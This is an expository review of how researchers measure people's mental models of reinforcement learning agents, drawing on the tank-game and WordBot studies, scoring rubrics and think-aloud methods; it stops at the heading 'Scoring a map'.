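# Measuring human mental models of reinforcement learning agents

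## What it means to have a mental model of a reinforcement learning agent

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which the person uses to explain and predict the system's behavior. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. Anyone who watches such an agent for a while forms a mental model of it, though that model may be inaccurate.

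Explainable reinforcement learning research tries to improve people's mental models of agents. The field has produced many methods, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers. Researchers test whether the methods help people much less often. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) criticize researchers for routinely leaving people out of their evaluations or asking them only for their opinions. Whether the methods help has practical importance for developers looking for faults in an agent and for people who must work alongside one.

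### How an agent chooses its actions

In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, for example, the player steers a character through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. At each step, an agent playing the game receives the current situation, which RL researchers call the state. In this case, the state is what is on the screen. The agent chooses an action, such as moving left. The game then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward.

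The reward defines what counts as doing well, and researchers can set it as they like. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained one Ms. Pacman agent with a reward of +1 for every dot eaten and another with a penalty of 0.5 for every step it stayed alive. Both agents had the same maze and moves, but the second earned the most reward by getting killed quickly.

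The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one gives each action a probability. In most modern agents the policy is encoded in a neural network, so nobody can read the rule directly.

Many agents choose by way of Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition of the quantity the agent is estimating:

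$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, π the policy and each *r* a reward. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over everything that might happen if the agent takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

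Once an agent has good Q-values, its policy can simply be to take the action with the highest one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes many RL algorithms as centred on estimating values, but Qing and colleagues also cover a large family that adjusts the policy directly, which suits continuous actions such as turning a steering wheel. Some agents in that family also estimate values to help with training, but they don't choose actions by comparing Q-values.

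### The explanations that studies show people

A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output. Reward bars chart how much each kind of reward contributes to a Q-value. Suppose attacking the left-hand target has a Q-value of 50, made up of +80 for damage to enemies and −30 for damage to friends, while attacking the right-hand one has a Q-value of 45, all of it from damage to enemies. The totals show only that the agent prefers left, while the bars also show that it does so despite the damage to its friends.

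Laypeople need these ideas explained in simpler words. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) told participants that saliency maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall" and that reward bars were the AI's prediction of its future score.

Video summaries show clips of the agent's typical behaviour or of critical moments. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different in the situation for the agent to act differently. Text explanations vary a lot. Towers and colleagues tested two, one that named only the agent's next action and one that described the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps.

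Some of these are local and explain a single choice, while others are global and describe the policy as a whole. Saulières reports that the field has not agreed on any further way to classify them.

### Where the idea of a mental model comes from

*What are mental models?*, a page on the website for psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory, traces the idea back through Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Two books titled *Mental Models* came out in 1983. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie describe Johnson-Laird's as a general account, and the other, a collection edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens, as dealing with how people understand particular things such as heat, electricity and falling objects.

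*Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) later summarised Johnson-Laird's theory, which holds that people reason by imagining the possibilities that fit what they start from, rather than by applying formal rules of logic. For example, someone who pictures a ball on a table can see at once that the table is under the ball.

The second book is closer to the problem of understanding an agent. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a chapter of that book, Norman describes watching people think aloud while doing arithmetic on pocket calculators. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. One user explained that "sometimes it doesn't register". This was a poor account of the machine, but the habit worked on every calculator they owned and saved them from remembering which ones needed clearing.

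Norman concluded from cases like this that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people mix up similar devices, and that people have limited ability to "run" a model in their heads to see what would happen. Even so, the purpose of a mental model is to let its owner understand and anticipate the system, so it has to be useful but need not be accurate.

Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, worried that "mental model" was becoming another word for "knowledge". In their working definition, a mental model is whatever lets a person describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. This definition carries over well to an RL agent, with its reward corresponding to what it is for and its policy to how it works. Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, use a wider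 definition for AI systems that also includes the user's own task, goals and situation.

### Why a mental model can only be inferred

Norman distinguishes four things that are easily confused: the system itself, the accurate description of it that designers or teachers draw up, the user's mental model, and the researcher's idea of the user's mental model. A study can only produce the last of these, because the researcher has to infer the user's mental model from what the user says or does.

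People's descriptions of their mental models can be misleading because much of what people know is not verbal. Rouse and Morris cite air traffic controllers who had trouble describing their "picture" of the traffic, and operators of an industrial process whose actions did not match what they had said they would do. People may also say what they think the questioner wants to hear.

Behavioural evidence has a different weakness, because many mental models can produce the same behaviour. Rouse and Morris point out that a model can be imperfect in infinitely many ways, so a model that fits a person's performance may not be the one the person holds.

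Asking people to describe their mental model of an agent may also change that model. Rouse and Morris compare this to the uncertainty principle in physics, but admit that the comparison is conjecture. The effect itself has better support. Hoffman and colleagues cite a body of research in which people came to understand something better by explaining it to themselves. A participant who has just spent an hour explaining an agent may well understand it better than one who only watched it.

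Rouse and Morris conclude that researchers will never be able to observe a person's mental model completely and should aim for useful results. Hoffman and colleagues are more hopeful. They think people can express how they understand a system if the method gives them enough structure. Both views can be right, provided researchers don't treat a test score as a copy of the mental model.

### Knowing one thing about an agent and not another

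"Understanding the agent" covers several kinds of knowledge. A person may know:

- its next action;
- its goal, meaning the reward it learned to pursue;
- its trade-offs, meaning how much of one kind of reward it gives up for another;
- its rule, meaning which features of a situation it responds to and how;
- when it fails, and why.

Gyevnar and Towers add the sub-goal, which is whatever the agent is trying to get done over its next handful of actions.

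They illustrate the differences with a small grid world in which a soldier protects a villager from skeletons. In their example, the soldier's next move is north, to defend the villager from a skeleton. A participant who thinks the soldier only cares about killing skeletons, and is going after that one, would also answer "north" and get full marks for the next action despite being wrong about the goal. Another participant might know that the soldier protects the villager but expect it to take a different bridge, and so get the goal right but the next action wrong.

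Towers and colleagues found something like the first case in their Ms. Pacman study. Knowing the agent's next action barely helped people identify its goal. They picked the right goal from a list of four 28.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The test was hard because each question concerned a single moment of play, and someone who had learned to predict a long run of actions might do better.

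Knowing why an agent fails is another separate part of a mental model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a study that tested whether 70 participants could recognise what had caused an agent to go wrong while it gathered ingredients and completed a recipe. A person can know which recipe the agent is making without knowing why it went the wrong way.

*Can you see how I learn?* (2025) sorted what observers inferred about an agent that was still learning, and counted 50 remarks about how it made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learned. Testing only whether people can predict the agent's next action misses much of this.

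### What to score the answers against

To mark an answer right or wrong, a researcher needs a record of the correct answer, called the ground truth. For RL agents, several records could serve as the ground truth, and they can conflict.

The simplest standard for scoring a participant's prediction is the logged action, which records what the agent did but not why. This standard can be unfair when the policy is stochastic. If the agent goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, a participant who predicts "left" will be marked wrong 40% of the time without having misunderstood anything. For questions about what the agent would have done in other circumstances, researchers can change the state and run the policy again.

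If an agent has Q-values, they come closer to the reasons for its actions than a log of its behavior does, but they are estimates and may be wrong. In the tank-battle game that Anderson and colleagues built for their experiment, the trained agent seemed never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Yet its Q-values included heavy penalties for damaging friends, even for many actions that attacked enemies. The researchers called this "paranoia" and traced it to a training method that learns while the agent is still exploring. A participant who says "friendly fire is not an issue for this agent" is therefore giving a reasonable description of the logged actions but missing something important about the Q-values.

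Towers and colleagues used the training reward as the correct answer about an agent's goal. Researchers know the reward for certain because they wrote it, but it records only what the agent was trained to do, which the agent may have learned to do badly. The reward is also a fair answer key only if different rewards lead to visibly different behaviour, so Towers and colleagues chose their four goals with that in mind. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, and suggest that researchers may have to label sub-goals by hand.

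The last kind of ground truth is an account of the agent by its designers or by experts, which researchers need when participants answer in their own words. Anderson and colleagues wrote a marking scheme in which four basic concepts about the agent were worth 25% each, with small bonuses for finer points and small deductions for errors. Hoffman and colleagues suggest counting how many of the concepts and relations in an expert's explanation also appear in the participant's. Such an account is the richest kind of ground truth, but also the most open to dispute because it is itself somebody's model of the agent. Rouse and Morris warn that engineers tend to assume everyone sees a system as an engineer would. A participant who understands the agent in other terms may therefore lose marks.

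### Reliability, validity and chance

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. For written answers, the usual check is inter-rater agreement, which is how often two people who score the same answers independently give the same score. Two of the researchers on the tank game separately labelled a fifth of the answers, using 18 labels, and agreed more than 80% of the time. Another check is to test the same person twice, but Norman observed that mental models are unstable, which makes a change in score hard to interpret. The test may be poor, or the person may have forgotten or learned something in between.

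A measure is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. Reliability does not guarantee validity, because two raters can agree perfectly when using a marking scheme that misdescribes the agent. Validity is also threatened when an explanation contains the answer to the test question, because the test then measures reading instead of the participant's mental model. Gyevnar and Towers raise this problem with counterfactual explanations, which commonly contain the answer to a counterfactual question.

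The chance level, the score expected from guessing, deserves more attention than it usually gets. The 28.7% in the Ms. Pacman study comes to 115 right answers out of 400. Guessing would produce 100 on average, and between 83 and 117 about 95% of the time, so 115 could easily be luck.

The same kind of result can sound much better when reported differently. In Towers and colleagues' study, each participant answered four questions per type of explanation. With saliency maps, 67 of the 100 participants got at least one right, which is about what guessing would give, since a guesser has a 68% chance of doing so (1 − 0.75⁴).

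The chance level can be higher than one divided by the number of options. If an agent moves north in 60% of the test situations, a participant who always answers "north" scores 60% while knowing only that the agent usually moves north.

A test has a floor effect when nearly everyone fails it and a ceiling effect when nearly everyone passes it. In either case, the test cannot distinguish people who saw a good explanation from people who saw none. For example, if an agent is in a corridor with one exit, any test in which people predict its next action will have a ceiling effect.

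### The catalogue of methods

Hoffman and colleagues list eleven methods for drawing out a person's mental model. Most of them come from older research on how people understand devices, processes and scientific ideas.

| Method | What the participant does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | Speaks their thoughts while doing a task | A transcript |
| Think-aloud with questions | Does the same, and answers the researcher's questions along the way | A transcript with answers on chosen points |
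| Task reflection | Describes their reasoning after the task, sometimes with a replay | A spoken or written account, or questionnaire answers |
| Structured interview | Answers prepared questions about the task afterwards | Answers on chosen aspects of the system |
| Card sorting | Groups concepts by how similar they are in meaning | A map of which concepts the person links |
| Nearest neighbour | Picks the explanation or diagram closest to their own belief | One choice from a set |
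| Self-explanation (teach-back) | Explains the system in their own words | An account that researchers can break into separate claims |
| Glitch detector | Looks for what is wrong in an explanation with planted errors | The errors found and missed |
| Prediction | Says what the system will do in test cases, and why | Predictions to mark, with reasons |
| Diagramming | Draws the concepts and the relations between them | A diagram that researchers can compare with an expert's |
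| ShadowBox | Lists good and bad points of an explanation, then sees an expert's list | Two lists to compare |

The catalogue omits goal identification, a test in which participants pick the agent's goal from a set of options. This test requires researchers to train a separate agent for each option. The catalogue also omits rating scales for satisfaction and trust, because Hoffman and colleagues treat them as measures of something other than the mental model.

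## Asking people to describe the agent: think-aloud, interviews and written accounts

The most direct way to find out how someone thinks an agent works is to ask them. Researchers can do this while the person is watching or playing, or ask for a spoken or written account afterward. Unlike multiple-choice tests, open questions let people mention things the researchers never thought of, but someone then has to turn their free-form answers into data.

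### Collecting the accounts

Most people need help to keep thinking aloud throughout a task. Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, asked 640 people to think aloud while solving arithmetic puzzles. Participants first practised on two easy puzzles. During the main task, software checked every 20 seconds whether they were talking enough and prompted them if they weren't. After each puzzle, they rated how fully they had voiced their thoughts, and anyone who answered 3 out of 5 or lower got a reminder to say more. Even so, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the task.

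In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) had 11 people play a word-guessing game with an RL agent and talk about their own strategy and the agent's as they played. The researchers then held semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. Interviews let researchers ask more about the points they care about, though Hoffman and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill.

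Written accounts are cheaper to collect than interviews. Everyone answers the same question in their own words, and no interviewer can steer them. But the researchers can't ask what a vague answer means. In the tank-game experiment, described below, some participants wrote that the agent would attack the "biggest threat". The researchers couldn't tell whether this meant the object with the most firepower or the one that felt most threatening.

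### Turning words into scores

Researchers first transcribe any speech. They then read some of the answers and draw up a code set, a list of labels with a definition for each. Gero and colleagues drew their labels from what people said. The tank-game researchers also read the answers first, but based their labels on an account of how the agent was supposed to work so they could mark the answers right or wrong.

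The definitions have to be strict enough for a second person to apply them. In the tank game, for example, a participant received the label for "prefers large forts to small ones" only by stating it as a general rule. Saying that the agent had once attacked a large fort did not count.

Next, the researchers check inter-rater agreement on a sample of the answers. The tank-game researchers measured it with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both raters applied divided by the number at least one of them applied. Suppose one rater gives an answer three labels and the other gives it the same three plus one more. The index is 3 out of 4, or 75%. If the code set has 18 labels, the raters also agree about the 14 that neither used, and counting those would raise their agreement to 17 out of 18, or 94%. The Jaccard index is therefore stricter than a measure that counts unused labels when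 most labels don't apply to most answers.

If agreement is high enough, one person usually labels the rest. The researchers can then count how often each label occurs, or assign points to the labels and total them for each participant.

All this is slow. Wurgaft and colleagues' human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 recordings, each at most three minutes long.

### Whether people can report what they think

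Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust such accounts. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended them with a theory that people can report what is in short-term memory, the small store that holds whatever they are attending to. People who speak while a thought is still there can report it fairly directly. If they speak later, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, and may fail or come up with a different thought. If they never attended to the thing in question, they can only infer an answer. Practice makes a skill harder to report because its steps no longer pass through short-term memory.

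The theory also matters for how researchers word questions. A participant asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can say yes without remembering anything, so the evidence is much better when the participant brings up X unprompted. Likewise, a participant who volunteers that an agent ignores enemy tanks gives better evidence of their mental model than one who agrees when asked.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the best-known attack on verbal reports, argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When people explain why they did something, they choose a cause that seems plausible, and they are right only if that cause happens to be the real one.

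Some of the evidence came from experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, participants completed a learning task with painful electric shocks and then agreed to repeat it. Those given a flimsy reason for repeating it had weaker bodily reactions to the shocks and learned faster than those given a good reason, as if the shocks now hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. In another, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion shifted towards the essay's position, and then misremembered their opinion of a week earlier as the same as their new one. Because of this second result, it is safer to collect an earlier and a later account of an agent and compare them than to ask participants how their understanding of it has changed.

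Ericsson and Simon replied that inaccurate reports come from asking people for information they never attended to. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. On this view, a person may be wrong about what influenced a choice and still describe accurately how they made it.

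Most of this dispute concerns people's reports about themselves, whereas a participant who describes an agent is reporting a belief about something else. Participants can say "it goes for the big forts" without understanding the causes of their own behaviour. The sceptical argument applies much more strongly when researchers ask participants why they made a particular prediction and treat the answer as a record of how they made it.

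Part of the argument still applies to descriptions of an agent, because a participant who remembers little about the agent can write a plausible account of how any sensible player would behave. Ericsson and Simon describe several ways in which people might answer a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" after many trials. They might recall a rule they actually followed, generalise from the few trials they remember, redo a trial in their heads and describe that, or draw on general knowledge of how one ought to do such tasks. These answers could all look the same. Ericsson and Simon therefore preferred questions about particular events, and gave the example of a study that asked pilots returning from combat to think of an occasion when they had felt disoriented. A researcher studying mental models of an agent could similarly replay one of the agent's decisions and ask participants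 about it.

### When the question changes the answer

Think-aloud studies can distort what they measure if talking about a task changes how people do it. The best evidence on this is a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, which covered 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked during a task with people who did it in silence. Simply thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (r = −.03, where 0 means no relationship), but describing or explaining their thoughts and actions made people perform better than those who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

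Wurgaft and colleagues later compared their think-aloud participants with 60 people who tried some of the same puzzles without being asked to think aloud. The think-aloud group solved 49% of the puzzles and the other group 53%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .067). The think-aloud group also took about seven seconds longer on average, but the same puzzles were hard for both groups.

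These results are less reassuring for studies of agents than they seem, because participants in such studies rarely just voice their thoughts. Gero and colleagues asked people to talk about the agent's strategy, and some played in pairs, so they also had to make themselves clear to a partner. This is much closer to describing and explaining, which does improve performance, and self-explanation also leads to learning.

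This is acceptable if researchers only want to compare groups who all answer the same questions. It is a bigger problem if they want to know how well ordinary users understand an agent, since nobody asks ordinary users to explain it every few minutes. A simple check would be to add a group that watches the agent in silence and answers only the final question.

### The tank-game experiment

The most thorough attempt to score people's descriptions of an RL agent is the tank-game experiment, reported most fully in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020). The researchers built their own game because commercial strategy games have so many possible actions that participants miss the important ones.

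The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Each quadrant holds an object, such as a fort, a town or another tank, which may be a friend or an enemy. At each decision point, the agent has to attack one of the four objects. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to friends or to itself. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map but keeps its damage, and the round ends when it dies.

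The participants were 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. The researchers divided them into four groups of about 31. One group saw only the game, another saw the game with saliency maps, a third saw it with reward bars, and the last saw it with both.

Each session lasted about two hours and began with a 20-minute tutorial. Participants then went through the same 14 decision points. At each one, they looked at the map, clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack, and wrote a few sentences about why. They saw what the agent did, along with their group's explanation of it, only after they had answered. They had 12 minutes for the first decision point and 8 for each of the rest. After the last one, they answered the question on which their description scores were based: "Please describe the steps in the agent's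 approach or method."

#### The marking scheme

Six researchers, including two of the agent's designers, read the answers and marked passages that seemed to reveal a mental model. Two researchers turned these passages into 18 labels, though the published appendix lists 25. Two people, one of them a designer of the agent, then independently labelled 20% of the answers, from about 25 people. They reached 90.2% agreement, and one researcher labelled the rest.

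These were the main items in the marking scheme. The first five rows cover the four basic concepts, the last of which the researchers split in two:

| What the participant wrote | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent follows some consistent rule | +25 |
| It tries to maximise its score | +25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | +25 |
| It prefers large forts to small ones | +12.5 |
| It prefers enemies with more health | +12.5 |
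| It ignores enemy tanks, or does little to save its friends | +10 |
| It has an exaggerated fear of what will happen if it lives too long | +10 |
| It looks ahead to future maps | +5 |
| It becomes reckless when it is about to die | +5 |
| It goes for weak targets that it can easily finish off | −5 |
| It tries to protect its friends | −5 |
| It tries to keep itself alive | −15 |
| It pursues some goal other than its score | −15 |

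For example, a participant might write, "The AI always attacks whichever enemy is worth the most points. It likes big forts, especially weak ones it can finish off, and it tries to stay alive." This answer earns 25 points each for consistency, score and enemies, plus 12.5 for size. It loses 5 for the claim about weak targets and 15 for the claim about staying alive, which leaves 67.5%.

The researchers tried several other weights for the bonuses and deductions, and found that these made little difference to how the groups compared.

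#### The descriptions

People who saw both explanations wrote better descriptions than people who saw neither (F = 8.37, p = .005). The published analysis implies the averages were about 23 points apart, with a typical spread of about 31 points within each group. This is a fairly large effect, but the two groups' scores still overlap a lot. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a random person who saw both explanations would outscore a random person who saw neither about 70% of the time.

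Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. Reward bars did help when the researchers compared everyone who had seen them with everyone who had not (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive (p = .086).

Of the 62 people who saw reward bars, 36 wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, compared with 10 of the 62 who did not see them. This concept was worth 25 points, so it alone put the reward-bar groups about 10 points ahead on average. Their whole lead was probably around 14 points, assuming that scores were as spread out as in the comparison of both explanations with neither. Most of the benefit of the reward bars therefore came from a single idea, which the bars presented directly, since the tutorial had introduced them as a prediction of the score.

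Some of those who left the idea out may have known it. The score was on the screen throughout, so people could easily have thought it too obvious to mention that the agent's goal was a high score. The reward bars may have taught people something about the agent, or reminded them to write down what they already knew. An open question can't show which happened, because people may not mention everything they know.

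The agent's "paranoia" about harming its friends is a better test of what people learned from the reward bars, because it was hard to see from the game alone. The agent's Q-values showed that it was wary of surviving into future maps where it might have only friends to attack. Only eight people noticed this, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance of all eight coming from the groups with bars would be about 0.3%. One of them wrote that the agent seemed "afraid of what might happen" if a map contained four friendly forts. The bars made it possible to spot this fault, but only eight of the 62 people who had them (13%) did so.

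Saliency maps may have had a different advantage, helping people notice that the agent behaved differently when close to death. Ten of the 15 people who noticed this had seen the maps, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be luck.

The benefits came with a higher workload. After the session, participants rated how demanding it had been on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with 21-point scales. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = .007), a moderate difference of about half a standard deviation (g = 0.54). People who saw both explanations also felt more pressed for time than the other groups' ratings would have predicted.

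#### Other reasons for the difference

The groups answered slightly different questions. At every decision point, the researchers asked people with saliency maps which map was most important and why, and asked people with reward bars the same about the bars. People with no explanations were not asked either question. People with both explanations were asked both, so the group that gave the best descriptions had also done the most explaining. Some of its advantage may have come from answering the questions rather than from seeing the explanations, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

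A smaller worry is that the researchers randomly assigned whole sessions to groups, rather than individual people. Two-thirds of the people who saw both explanations were engineering students, compared with 39% of those who saw neither. This imbalance probably didn't matter much, because across the whole experiment engineering students scored only slightly better than others (r = 0.08).

Experience with strategy games mattered more. Among people who saw no explanation, those with at least ten hours of experience wrote clearly better descriptions (r = 0.44) but were hardly any better at predicting the agent's actions (r = 0.09). They may have had a better general grasp of the agent, which didn't help them predict particular choices. Or they may have known how to talk about strategy games, and the marking scheme gave them credit for that.

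#### The predictions

The prediction results differed from the description results. The original scoring, which researchers later revisited, gave one point for the right object and none for any other, with a chance level of 25%. No group was the most accurate overall, but each of the four was the most accurate at several decision points.

The participants with both explanations had written the best descriptions, but they were the least accurate group at decision points 6, 9 and 11, where those with no explanation were the most accurate. Anderson and colleagues attributed this to overload. Participants with both explanations had up to four rows of saliency maps to look at as well as the bars, while the saliency group had only one row. One participant complained that it was "confusing all around" to work out what mattered.

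People's accuracy depended a lot on the situation. At decision point 5 there was only one enemy on the map, and nearly everyone predicted the agent's action correctly. At decision point 4 only 19 people did. The agent left alone an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city, and most people had expected it to intervene. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. This makes sense given its training, since none of its six kinds of reward was for damaging a tank, but a human player would not play this way. People who had seen reward bars did better at all three decision points with enemy tanks.

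Nobody seemed to improve with practice. Dodge and Burnett (2020), two of the researchers on the experiment, suggest in *Position* that people saw too little of the agent. It had trained for 30,000 games, and a two-hour session had time for only 14 decisions. They compare this to looking at a large amount of behaviour "through a tiny peephole". The same limit applies to people's descriptions of the agent, since they can only describe behaviour they have seen.

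The reasons people gave for their predictions show what they were paying attention to. Two researchers labelled a fifth of these reasons and agreed more than 80% of the time. People who saw only reward bars justified an average of 3.5 of their 14 predictions by imagining what the next set of bars would look like, while people who saw only saliency maps justified an average of 1.0 by imagining the next map. The reward-bar group also referred to the situation on the game map less often than any other group, an average of 9.1 times compared with 11.6 for people with no explanation. To some extent, the reward-bar group was learning to predict the explanation, which did not reliably help them predict what the agent would do.

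### Whether the rubric describes the agent

The description scores are accurate only to the extent that the four concepts behind them match the agent's behavior. Anderson and colleagues introduce these concepts as what the designers "wanted the agent to abide by", but an agent that learns by trial and error may do something else.

It did at decision point 6, where the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant who had seen no explanation predicted this correctly, "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". Another, who had seen both explanations, got it wrong after reasoning that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points). In a final description, the second participant's belief would earn 12.5 points, while the first's would earn nothing, or lose 5 points if the rater read it as a general preference for weak targets.

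The rubric says only that the agent *generally* prefers healthy enemies, which one decision doesn't refute. But at decision points 10 and 12 the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, so three of the 14 decisions fit the rule badly. A participant could reasonably have concluded from the evidence on the screen that health was not a reliable guide, and would have missed those 12.5 points.

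The other basic concepts are better measures, but participants could get two of them without learning much about this agent. Anyone who understood the rules could guess that the agent would try to score points by attacking enemies. Consistency is easier still, since a participant could earn those 25 points by stating almost any general rule. In principle, someone could score 75% by describing how any competent player would approach the game. Traits peculiar to this agent, such as its indifference to tanks and its exaggerated fear, were worth 10 points each.

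The group with both explanations may still have understood the agent better, and everyone's descriptions were scored with the same scheme. But the score measures how closely a description matches the designers' intentions, which could help explain how the group with the best descriptions made the worst predictions at some decision points.

Researchers can fix this fairly easily by running the trained agent on thousands of maps and counting how often it chooses the healthier of two similar enemies, or the larger fort. Anderson and colleagues had already taken game states from 16,855 games to set the colour scale of the saliency maps. Researchers could then score each statement by how often it holds, giving full marks at 95% and very few at 55%.

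### An answer key built from behaviour

Gero and colleagues did something like this for WordBot, their word-guessing agent. In the game, one player gives one-word hints about a secret word and the other tries to guess it. WordBot's hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant", even though its large database of general knowledge included the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Someone who knew how the researchers had built WordBot might therefore overestimate its knowledge of Paris.

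The researchers based their description of WordBot partly on its record in actual games. 35% of its hints about places were bad, compared with 11% of its hints about food. It gave synonyms 29% of the time and antonyms 11%. It did not remember earlier rounds, and it rarely changed its hints in response to a wrong guess.

In the think-aloud study, players gave hints in five games and guessed in another five. The researchers sorted 100 of their remarks under ten labels. The most common label, at 18%, covered moments when WordBot did something unexpected and the player was confused or began to distrust it. One player who got the hints "chill" and "hectic" for the same word said "I'm confused." Remarks about patterns in the hints made up 16%, and remarks about what WordBot did or didn't know made up 14%.

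Surprises were useful to the researchers because players had to decide whether they or WordBot had made the mistake. Some tried hard to justify a bad hint, while others immediately blamed WordBot for hints that made sense in hindsight. Players often changed their minds about how WordBot worked when they learned the secret word. A written account at the end of the session would probably have recorded only their final view.

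The researchers then wrote a survey based on the think-aloud results and gave it to 89 people who had played online. Combining the methods made sense because eleven people talking freely showed what players have beliefs about, and the survey showed how common those beliefs were in a larger group. Players who won less often were more likely to believe, wrongly, that WordBot remembered previous games (an average rating of 4.4, against 3.6 for those who won more) and that it adjusted its hints to their guesses (4.6 against 3.9). Playing ten rounds instead of five made no significant difference to the answers. The study doesn't establish whether better understanding helped people win or winning helped them understand.

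*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) builds on this work and argues that the moves people make in a game are also evidence of their mental models. A player who keeps choosing hints that only make sense if WordBot remembers the last round shows that they believe it does, even if they never say so.

### Coding answers with language models

Most of these studies have stayed small because coding transcripts is laborious. Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work. A speech-recognition program transcribed their recordings, and a language model removed transcripts with nothing relevant. Another model turned each remaining transcript into a diagram of the steps the person had tried, such as adding 3 and 5 and then multiplying the result by 3. Software checked the diagrams for errors, such as numbers the person hadn't been given, and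 sent faulty ones back for correction up to five times.

To check the models' coding, two of the researchers coded 50 of the recordings by hand. All seven models agreed with the humans significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, although the best came fairly close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, coded the full set of 4,947 recordings in less than two hours for $74. The researchers estimate that a person would have needed 816 hours. Newer models would probably agree with people more closely.

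Descriptions of an agent would be harder to code than arithmetic in one respect, because software can check a sum such as 3 plus 5 without interpreting what the participant meant. A model would have to interpret a remark like "it seems scared of dying" using a written definition, as a human rater does. At least two people would still need to code a sample, so that researchers could compare how well the model agrees with people to how well people agree with each other.

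The time saved by using a model to score descriptions would be most useful for trying out different rubrics. A team that doubts its rubric after using human raters must either keep it or have the descriptions scored again. The tank-game researchers could have a model score all 124 descriptions twice, once against the designers' intentions and once against what the agent actually did, and check whether the same group scored highest both times.

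## Asking people to draw or sort what they know

In a diagramming task, also called concept mapping, participants write down concepts, draw arrows between them and label each arrow with a relation. The diagram shows how participants connect their ideas about an agent, which researchers would have to work out for themselves from a prose description. In less demanding tasks, participants sort cards into groups, choose between ready-made diagrams, or criticise somebody else's explanation. Most of the evidence on how well these tasks work comes from students and trainees, who mapped school subjects or machines rather than RL agents.

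### Drawing a concept map

The smallest unit of a concept map is a proposition, which is two concepts joined by a labelled link, such as "chain – turns – rear wheel". Researchers can leave participants to think of everything themselves, give them a list of concepts, or give them a nearly finished map with blanks to fill in. *Comparison of the Reliability and Validity of Scores* (Ruiz-Primo, Schultz and colleagues, 2001) compared filling in blanks with building a map from scratch, and concluded that building one better reflects how students' understanding differs. A common compromise is to supply the concepts but let participants choose the links and write the labels.

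Supplying a list of terms makes people's concept maps easier to compare, but it also gives them hints. In the tank-game experiment, only eight of 124 people noticed that the agent was acting to avoid bad outcomes it predicted on future maps. If the researchers had handed out a list that included "future maps", more people would probably have found something to connect it to.

Researchers can also draw the map themselves from what someone says in an interview. Carley and Palmquist (1992), for example, coded interviews between students and their teachers into propositions. Participants then don't have to learn to draw a map, but the researcher has to decide which remarks count as links. Revell and Stanton (2012), in *Models of models*, complain that work on mental models often leaves unclear where a model came from and what biases affected it. That complaint applies especially to maps that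 researchers draw from other people's words.

### Scoring a map

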